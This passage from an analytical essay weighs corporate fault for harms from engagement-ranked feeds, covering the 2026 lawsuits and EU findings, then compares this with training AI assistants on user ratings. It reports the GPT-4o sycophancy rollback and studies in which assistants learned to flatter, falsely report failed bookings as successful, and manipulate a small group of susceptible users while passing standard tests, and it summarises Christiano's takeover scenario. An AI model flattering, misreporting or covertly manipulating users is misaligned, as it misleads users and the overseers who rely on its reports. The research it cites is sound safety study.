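The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a weapons factory, knowing that this will kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale. The first pilot's act may satisfy the doctrine of double effect, but the second's can't, because the second pilot's plan fails if the civilians survive.

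We can apply the same test to a feed by asking whether the company's plan would still have succeeded if the harm had not occurred. Activity on Facebook held steady when the company stopped counting angry reactions, so its plan didn't depend on the anger. The "bad for the world" posts are a harder case, because people visited less when the feed contained fewer of them. If those posts brought people back, the harm was part of how Facebook got its visits. But the model may also have demoted harmless posts that people missed, in which case the lost visits came from the model's mistakes.

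A known harm is awkward for a company to defend either way. If the company would lose nothing by fixing it, the harm was never a means to anything, but the company has no benefit to justify it. If the company would lose a lot, it can weigh that benefit against the harm, but the harm may have been helping to produce the benefit.

Even when a harm is known, an expensive fix can be the wrong choice. A government that raises a speed limit knows that more people will die, but few people call this murder, since drivers as a group get faster journeys and bear most of the risk. Facebook's users also get something from each visit, but the company keeps the revenue, and some of the harm falls on people who don't use Facebook, such as the targets of a rumor. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer proposed that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at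 some sacrifice to themselves. By that standard, a firm should be judged largely by how many visits it was willing to lose to reduce the harm.

Some philosophers reject the doctrine. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that people are responsible for all the consequences they foresee, whether or not they want them. Ordinary opinion seems to be in between. In an experiment published by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in 2003, people read about a company chairman who hears that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and starts it anyway. Of these readers, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment and he was equally indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. A firm that foresees a harm and doesn't care should therefore expect the public to treat the harm as deliberate, even if a lawyer would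 call it reckless.

### YouTube before and after the warnings

YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 to get rid of misleading thumbnails, and the worst of the later side effects were hard to foresee. The launch could be judged an accident or, more severely, negligence, since uploaders had quickly learned to exploit click counts and a careful company would have asked how they would exploit watch time. Negligence seems a harsh verdict for 2012, when the obvious alternative was to keep counting clicks. It fits the last years of the billion-hour campaign better, when YouTube had quarterly targets for viewing and its engineers' paper on the ranker discussed clickbait but not misinformation.

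The question changes in 2016, when YouTube turned down Zunger's proposal to stop recommending borderline videos. In YouTube's defense, it had one engineer's proposal rather than a measurement of harm, and demoting lawful videos brings accusations of censorship no matter who decides which ones to demote. YouTube says it started using a "responsibility" measure in 2017. The best study of Americans' browsing from 2016 to 2019 found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos.

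The case for judging YouTube severely starts with its 2019 change, which was roughly what Zunger had proposed and which YouTube says worked. YouTube also says that recommended borderline videos are only a small part of all viewing, so the burden of the change (B in Hand's formula) must have been small, and even a modest chance of harm would have justified acting earlier. YouTube can fairly be accused of recklessness about what its recommender promoted from 2016 to 2019. It is much harder to show that YouTube knew it was harming viewers. If lawyers did advise staff not to look for bad videos, the charge would be closer to willful blindness, but that account comes from one anonymous executive.

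### Facebook before and after the memos

Facebook's January 2018 change is the easier one to call negligent at launch. The company had research behind its goal of more contact between friends, asked users what they found meaningful, and expected them to spend less time on the site, which are all reasons for leniency. But an employee had asked whether extra weight for emoji would favor controversial posts, and the answer was "It's possible." Even that limited warning is fairly good evidence that a careful firm would have tested for the risk.

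By April 2019 Facebook had heard about the problem from users, publishers, political parties and its own researchers. A year later Zuckerberg reportedly declined to extend the downstream MSI fix to all posts if doing so would materially reduce MSI.

His defenders have several good points. Facebook had already applied the fix to civic and health posts, where the stakes were highest, and it cut the weight of emoji the same year. MSI was the company's estimate of what people found valuable as well as a commercial measure, so a large fall might have meant that users were losing something they liked. The record of his decision is also someone else's summary. And if removing reshares had no detectable effect on attitudes over three months, as the 2020 experiments found, he may have been right to doubt that the fix would do much for politics.

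The decision had nearly everything that separates a choice from an oversight. The person with the authority to change the ranking had heard about a specific side effect and a remedy that had worked in early tests, and he made the remedy depend on its effect on the metric that was causing the problem. By 2020, Facebook knew how its ranking affected what the feed contained. It was reckless at most about the feed's effect on politics, because it could not have been practically certain of an effect that researchers still struggle to find.

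Myanmar shows why the size of the possible loss matters. Facebook knew by 2014 that hateful posts about the Rohingya were a problem, since it agreed to offer stickers against them. Nobody could have put a number on the chance that such posts would contribute to mass violence. But when thousands of lives are at stake, even a small chance makes the risk unjustifiable, and hiring more reviewers who could read Burmese would have cost little by comparison.

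For teenagers, the dispute over Project Mercury is more directly about what Meta knew. If Meta stopped the research because it disliked the results, as the school districts allege, that would look like willful blindness. If its scientists honestly thought that participants' expectations had skewed the results, stopping was a defensible scientific decision, though a company worried about its users could have paid for a better study.

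### What the Los Angeles jury decided

Courts had begun to answer this question by 2026. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health problems. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies.

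The punitive half is more serious than the word "negligence" suggests. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Its definition of malice includes "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, which is close to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness.

Scientific American reported that the jurors faulted the companies for design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and for failing to warn users about risks. Both features work the same way however the app ranks its content, even if the feed is chronological. The verdict is therefore evidence that a jury will blame a company for making an app hard to put down, but only indirect evidence of what jurors would think of a ranking objective that favors long sessions.

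In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial, and MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that she also declined to overturn the verdict. Meta and Google gave notice of appeal in July. One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it is a video service, not social media. That distinction may matter to an appeals court, but a viewer who can't stop watching is in much the same position on either kind of site.

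K.G.M. was a bellwether, a case that lawyers and judges select from thousands of similar ones to see how juries respond. So far no second jury has reached a verdict. The next two young people whose cases came up either settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection then began in late October for a trial against Snap, in which a 16-year-old and an 18-year-old blamed compulsive use on features such as autoplay. They had already settled with the other companies, and Snap settled in early November, before its chief executive could testify (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, Reuters). The next trials should begin in March 2027. Outsiders can learn little about fault from a settlement, because a company may pay to avoid a bad precedent, a long trial or embarrassing testimony.

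The first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. But in November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four other districts, agreeing with a lower court that they couldn't sue for negligence or nuisance (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). A student may be able to show that an app harmed her even when a school can't recover the cost of coping with many such students.

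### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and ended in a settlement eight days later. The California Attorney General had alleged that Meta designed features that drive compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) described a claim that the company "knowingly exposed" young users to serious mental harm, which would be a higher grade of fault than the negligence the Los Angeles jury found. Because of the settlement, the court will not decide whether that claim was true. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed the judge's approval when Meta announced it (Fortune, 2026).

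Reports differ on the size of Meta's settlement with the states. According to the New Jersey attorney general's figures in PPC Land, Meta has firmly committed about $12.1 billion and could pay up to $17.1 billion if the states reach similar settlements with its competitors. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) puts the maximum at $18 billion. Reports also differ on the number of states. Alabama's announcement lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, while Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* counts 48 states. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general called the money "peanuts".

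Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. The maximum works out to about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion and about 3% of its net income. Although the sum is large for a settlement, it is a small deterrent if deterrence means making the harmful option less profitable than the safe one.

The changes to the apps may matter more. Meta (2026) promised daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, default blocks at night and muted notifications during school hours. The daily limit is two hours, according to PPC Land. The limit changes the incentive in Kleinberg's model of impulsive users, because a ranker gains nothing from keeping a teenager scrolling into a third hour. Within the two hours, it can still show whatever holds attention best.

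The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes this complaint about the whole business. The campaign group argues that capturing young people's attention is the business model "working as intended". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* welcomes the agreement but objects that important engagement-maximizing features stay on by default. Independent auditors will check that the protections work. Tech Policy Press reported that Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness they find, but that their recommendations are otherwise non-binding.

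Meta has a reasonable answer to some of this. Teenagers who reach a limit on one app can move to another, as the Instagram users in the 2020 experiments did. Meta's offer to pay more if its rivals settle also gives the states a reason to pursue those rivals. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Google and TikTok could settle for about $5.3 billion and some design changes, or face lawsuits while Meta presents itself as the industry's model.

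### False statements in New Mexico

New Mexico has brought two cases against Meta. In March 2026 a jury found the company liable in the state's child-safety case and set penalties of up to $375 million, TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reported. A court has since ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer after the state accused it of enabling the sexual exploitation of young people and harm to their mental health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*.

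The $25 billion penalty comes from a lawsuit that the state filed in 2021, after a political consulting firm harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In September 2026 a jury found 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. The violations were false or misleading statements about privacy and about Facebook's efforts against misinformation and hate speech. A judge later set the amount, which averages about $580 per violation, compared with a maximum of $5,000.

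These findings concern what Meta told people, including whether it profits from hate speech and misinformation. They don't establish that the ranking objective rewarded hate, since a company can lie about a harmless product. Still, deception has some bearing on fault, because a firm that misleads people about a problem usually knows the problem exists. Meta plans to appeal and calls the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

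### The European Commission and the ranking itself

Under Europe's Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms have duties that apply even if nobody has proved an injury. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that they must remove illegal content and also identify and reduce the risks their design creates, including risks to public health and minors. A company that prefers not to know about side effects, and so never looks for them, has therefore broken its duty to assess them, whatever the effects turn out to be. The degree of fault still matters, because the act provides for fines when a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently.

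In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the act, preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought TikTok should disable infinite scroll and introduce effective breaks, among other changes, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion based on the $186 billion in sales ByteDance hoped for in 2025, a figure reported by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

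In July the Commission also issued preliminary findings against Meta. In November it issued them against TikTok again, this time over the recommender's "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Of all the 2026 proceedings, this one comes closest to judging a ranking objective. It alleges that when a troubled teenager spends a long time on a video about weight loss, TikTok's software treats this as a sign of interest and shows more such videos, which is almost exactly a rewarded side effect.

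The proposed remedy also concerns ranking. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, make their controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. It also wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană, decizie preliminară. Feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă regulile digitale*. NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes* reports only that TikTok should "potentially" stop. The Commission objects that tapping "not interested" may not change much, because the software gives viewing time priority over the user's request.

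Dropping viewing time would remove the signal that most directly rewards compulsion. But TikTok would need a replacement, and explicit preferences are scarce because few people use any control besides "follow". If TikTok used likes and comments instead, it could end up with Facebook's problem from 2018. So the request for regular testing may be more useful, provided the tests measure harm as well as activity.

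TikTok says that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort how its platform works. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can see the evidence, reply and offer changes before any final decision. The investigation is almost three years old. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, blames the slow pace on the act's reliance on platforms' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants Europe to set binding standards and make companies prove that they meet them. Whatever the outcome, the formal notice affects the question of fault, because TikTok can no longer say that nobody told it about the risk.

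### Section 230 and free speech

American plaintiffs have concentrated on scrolling and autoplay partly because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that Section 230 should undo the K.G.M. verdict because the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The argument has some merit, since people scroll to see the content. But a child might spend much less time on the same videos if the site stopped after each one, and the company decides whether it does.

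In the federal cases, the trial court ruled that Section 230 bars claims about some features tied to a platform's role as a publisher, but not all the claims. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal immediately. *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* (Hamit, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed their appeals in August, ruling that the law gives companies a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Over 3,000 cases were pending at the time. The court didn't decide how far the defense reaches, and Meta can raise it again after a final judgment.

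A claim against the ranking objective would be harder to bring than one against autoplay, because deciding which posts to show resembles publishing. The First Amendment creates a second obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. It did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (August 2024), another federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and therefore not protected by Section 230.

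Together these rulings make it hard for a company to rely fully on both defenses. If the ranking is the company's own speech, its First Amendment defense is stronger and its Section 230 defense is weaker. If the ranking merely passes on what users seem to want, as Facebook and YouTube have often suggested, the First Amendment defense weakens. Engagement-optimized feeds that also apply content rules combine the company's own speech with what users seem to want, and the Supreme Court hasn't said how to treat them.

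Some people who raise free speech concerns are not defending the companies. To apply special limits to teenagers, a platform has to identify them, and Lawfare points out that this means collecting information about every user, which threatens anonymous speech. In OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), a commentator named Jain worries about young people's rights to speak and find information online. Dittmer wants stricter rules for feeds but opposes bans on teenagers, arguing that they regulate children instead of companies.

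Liability for recommendations could also restrict speech less visibly. A company that might have to pay when a depressed teenager sees sad videos could stop recommending anything about depression, including videos by people who have recovered from it. A rule against using viewing time as a signal avoids some of this danger because it applies to videos on every subject. It would still affect some subjects more than others, because some hold people's attention without prompting them to press a button such as "like".

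## What does the case suggest about training AI assistants on commercial proxies?

The European Commission wants TikTok to learn less from how long people watch and more from what they say they want. OpenAI's AI assistant, ChatGPT, already lets users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update trained partly on those ratings, and withdrew it within days because the assistant had started to flatter people. The episode is the closest parallel so far to what happened at YouTube and Facebook.

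### The withdrawn update

Developers build an assistant by training a language model on a large amount of text and then adjusting its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage. The model writes several responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI chooses the weight of each signal, much as Facebook chose how many points to give a comment.

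The April update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, combined changes involving user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

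An invented example shows how training can favor flattery without anyone wanting it. A user describes a foolish business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from user ratings gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

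The order reverses when user ratings count for more than 37.5%. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model's behavior looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, yet its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. Managers had to weigh the favorable results against the testers' unease, and they decided to launch the model.

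OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It blamed the model's behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" but praised the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

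In its second account, OpenAI announced a more important change, saying it would block a launch over problems such as unreliability or a bad personality even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to its testers' impressions and let volunteers try some models early. Zuckerberg's reported condition for the downstream MSI fix put the metric first, whereas OpenAI's new rule allows judgments about quality to overrule metrics, though outsiders can't see how often that happens.

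### Why approval rewards agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains the assistant to score well with that model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards. Suppose a model answers a question with a false premise 100 times and goes along with the premise in 20 answers. If 5 of the 10 highest-scoring answers go along with it, training towards those ten pushes the rate from 20% towards 50%. If only one of them does, training reduces sycophancy. Training can therefore increase sycophancy even if the average rater doesn't prefer it.

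*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could disempower people in ways they would regret. These were a small share of the total, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the disempowering ones. The paper acknowledges that some people may simply want to defer to an assistant.

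Sycophancy remains a problem in 2026. By May, Anthropic had reported finding sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to an extract that Willison quoted. These subjects had the highest rates, and the company was assessing its own product using its own definition of sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human judges. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a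 supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure of 49% seems to be the average of these three numbers, although the last one has no human comparison. The Decoder describes a poster who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. Reddit users explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then tested the effect on people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read either a supportive or a critical reply. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight turns. All ratings used seven-point scales.

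| Sycophantic compared with critical replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |

After a single conversation, people who received flattering replies were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not protect them from its influence.

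People reported these intentions minutes after the conversation, so the results don't show how many friendships suffer. Comparing flattery with a critical chatbot also makes its effect look larger, because some of the difference comes from the criticism. The researchers had no neutral version to compare because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a warm, validating tone doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed its judgment, and that whether such a tone is bad depends on the context. For example, someone who has just lost a job may need sympathy before advice.

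Users' preference for flattering replies makes the metric much harder to repair. Twitter could have learned from a survey that users wanted fewer of the political tweets its ranking favored, but Cheng's participants thought the sycophantic replies were better. Asking users whether they are satisfied would make this problem worse.

### Training on approval, sales and engagement

If users' approval rewards flattery, training harder on approval might produce worse behavior. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small language models that had already been through safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the assistant with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on those ratings and had it talk to the simulated users again.

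In one setting, the assistant tried to book a flight or other ticket, but the booking software always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence liked being encouraged, and the assistant learned to encourage them. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

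The most worrying result came from a version in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. Suppose that ordinary users rate good advice 0.8, while susceptible users rate good advice 0.2 and harmful encouragement 0.9. An assistant that always gives good advice averages 0.788 (0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2), and one that targets the 2% averages 0.802. An A/B test would show a gain of almost 2% in satisfaction, and 98% of users would have no reason to complain.

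The obvious safeguards were unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

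The simulated users are the weak point. The researchers decided what would please them, and they concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The results resemble those of earlier simulations of recommenders that learn to change their users, some of which Carroll also worked on. They show that training on approval can teach manipulation when manipulation earns approval, but not how often real users would reward it. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable, so the experiments provide little evidence about long-term manipulation.

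El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models competing for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another language model played twenty people, who compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the training, also on the audience's reasons. A separate model then checked the new messages for misrepresentation and disinformation. The table gives the results of training with reasons.

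| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Harms, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm measured, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The 188.6% rise in disinformation emphasized in the paper's summary is Qwen's result on social media, where the count went from roughly 17 posts in 1,024 before training to roughly 49 after it. One of the flagged posts said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article's figure was at least 78. On the same task, Llama's posts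 became more popular and less misleading.

The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that won the most sales raised deception by 5.7%. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly sold better, so some of the increase in deception may come from additional training of any kind rather than from training to win customers. The best evidence that the simulated audience was realistic is a test in which people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did, but that test measured persuasion, not honesty.

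*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan, et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. In week-long A/B tests with real users, seven of eight new models beat the model they were compared with, and the best raised the depth of engagement by 19.4%. Because data from real users were noisy, Meta relied mainly on trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. It used only two predictions of user behavior to select training examples, the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. Meta also measured safety and how well the models followed instructions, which improved greatly, while violations of instructions fell sharply. But the A/B tests of engagement couldn't show whether people were better off for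 chatting longer.

### Where the parallel with feeds holds

A user's reply within ten minutes is the same kind of proxy as a minute of viewing. The user may reply because they enjoy the conversation, because the last answer was wrong, or because they have nobody else to talk to at two in the morning.

Short tests on the metric also influence launches in both industries. In OpenAI's case, people inside the company vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but it is hard to argue against a favorable A/B test with a feeling. The company knew about the risk, but nobody had measured the harm, so the episode resembles negligence more than a knowing choice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users who noticed the flattery also disagreed about whether it was intended. Some called it a by-product of training, and many others called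 it a deliberate decision to keep people engaged.

Thumbs-up data also miss harm to people who aren't in the conversation. If an assistant persuades a man that he was right to insult his sister, he may click thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate the response. Engagement data from feeds have the same gap. Ratings also miss failures that users can't see, like the failed bookings in Williams's experiment, and these failures will matter more as assistants do more work out of sight.

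Competition adds pressure, because a firm whose assistant disagrees with people may lose them to a competitor whose assistant doesn't. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and call for audits before release. But OpenAI withdrew a model within days even though its test users had preferred it, whereas Facebook did not stop rewarding angry reactions until 2020. Firms can therefore resist competitive pressure, at least when the fault is embarrassing and the previous version is ready to be restored.

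### Where it is weaker

A feed can only choose among things other people have made, and publishers may need months to learn what its ranking rewards. An assistant writes its own answers, so it can flatter every user on every subject as soon as training has taught it to. The side effects that training rewards therefore appear faster and are more personal. Responsibility for them is also clearer, because no outside uploader made the content.

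*Affective AI Safety* (2026) points out that assistants are also more dangerous because people can form a relationship with them over time. Praise means more when it seems to come from someone who knows you, and people may find the harm harder to recognize.

The variety of training signals is more reassuring. Training an assistant partly on whether its answers are correct strongly discourages it from agreeing with obvious errors, whereas the ranker that YouTube described in 2016 rewarded expected watch time. But most large recommenders have since adopted several objectives too, and the April update shows that a mixture can fail. OpenAI's other signals had kept sycophancy down until changes that each looked harmless shifted the balance.

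Assistants are easier to test than recommenders, which is their largest advantage. A researcher can ask an assistant the same question twice, once as a supporter of a policy and once as an opponent, and see whether its judgment changes. This takes minutes and needs no real users. Measuring what a feed does requires real people with their own followed accounts, and a baseline that others can dispute. Developers already attack their own chatbots to find weaknesses, and *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) proposes doing the same to recommenders.

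OpenAI could have run such a test in April 2025, but its launch process didn't include one. Williams's results show a limit of testing that is harder to overcome. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, a general test will probably miss it. To catch it, the company has to examine conversations like those it trained the model on, which outsiders usually don't have.

Language models and recommenders are also merging. *CORAL* (2026) describes a language model that manages live recommenders on two large social platforms. It monitors the system's signals, changes how the recommender divides its resources, measures the result and stores it for the next attempt. In A/B tests it raised engagement and made the system cheaper to run, doing work that human engineers used to do. It doesn't yet change the ranking. A Facebook employee questioned the weight on emoji reactions in advance, but a system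 like CORAL would raise such a concern only if somebody had set it up to look for that harm.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that proxies like these could lead to disaster. He thought the usual picture of a malicious machine seizing power was probably wrong. His first scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Trial and error can find messages that get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find ones that help him decide whether he *should*, because no quick measurement shows whether you succeeded.

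Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it favors goals that are easy to measure. In Christiano's first scenario, companies would pursue profit as a measure of the value they deliver, and police would pursue few complaints and a feeling of security. For a while, people would notice when a proxy went wrong and improve it. Christiano expected this work to become too complicated for people, who would then hand it to machines that pursue measurable goals of their own. Humanity would gradually lose control of its future, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that something had gone wrong. In a second scenario, systems that seek influence for its own sake behave well until they no longer need to.

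The history of feeds matches the early steps of the first scenario quite well. YouTube repaired its ranking several times, and each repair fixed something but left other problems. The later steps don't match. Facebook's engineers could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero whenever their managers agreed, and it stayed at zero. According to *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, part of a summary of the debate over Christiano's essay, even his first scenario involves systems that act with considerable independence. A ranker that sorts posts by a weighted sum has far less independence than that.

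### Two objections

One objection is that the harms came from ordinary corporate incentives, not from anything specific to AI. Long before machine learning, tabloids sold outrage and food companies sold products that were hard to stop eating. On this view, the decisive events at Facebook were meetings where people chose visits over other goals, so the remedy is law and better management, not research on AI. Christiano himself wrote that in the short term his scenario would not look so different from corporate lobbying.

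This is right about why known harms lasted, but it explains less about where they came from. A tabloid editor has to think of the lurid headline, whereas nobody at YouTube thought of recommending misleading thumbnails, and nobody on Williams's team told the assistant to mention the weather in New York. Optimization produced those methods because they scored well, and it produced a new one when the researchers blocked the first. Managers can't overrule a strategy they don't know about, so better management would still need technical ways to discover what a system has learned.

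The other objection is that the evidence of harm from feeds is too weak to serve as a precedent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) presents social media as a clear case of an optimizer doing what its objective rewards: "If outrage increases attention, the system learns outrage." But the evidence that outrage draws more engagement is mixed, and most feed experiments found small or undetectable effects on people's politics and mood. If a decade of engagement ranking did so little damage, training assistants on engagement might be tolerable too.

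The objection is strong against the argument that feeds wrecked democracy and that chatbots will therefore do worse. It is weaker against the narrower claim that optimizing a proxy changes what a system produces in ways its makers didn't ask for. The evidence for that claim includes Facebook's memos and the angrier tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, and OpenAI saw it happen to its own product. How much flattery harms people over months is a separate question. Small effects from feeds can't answer it in either direction, because chatbots give people personal advice, such as whether to apologize, and feeds don't.
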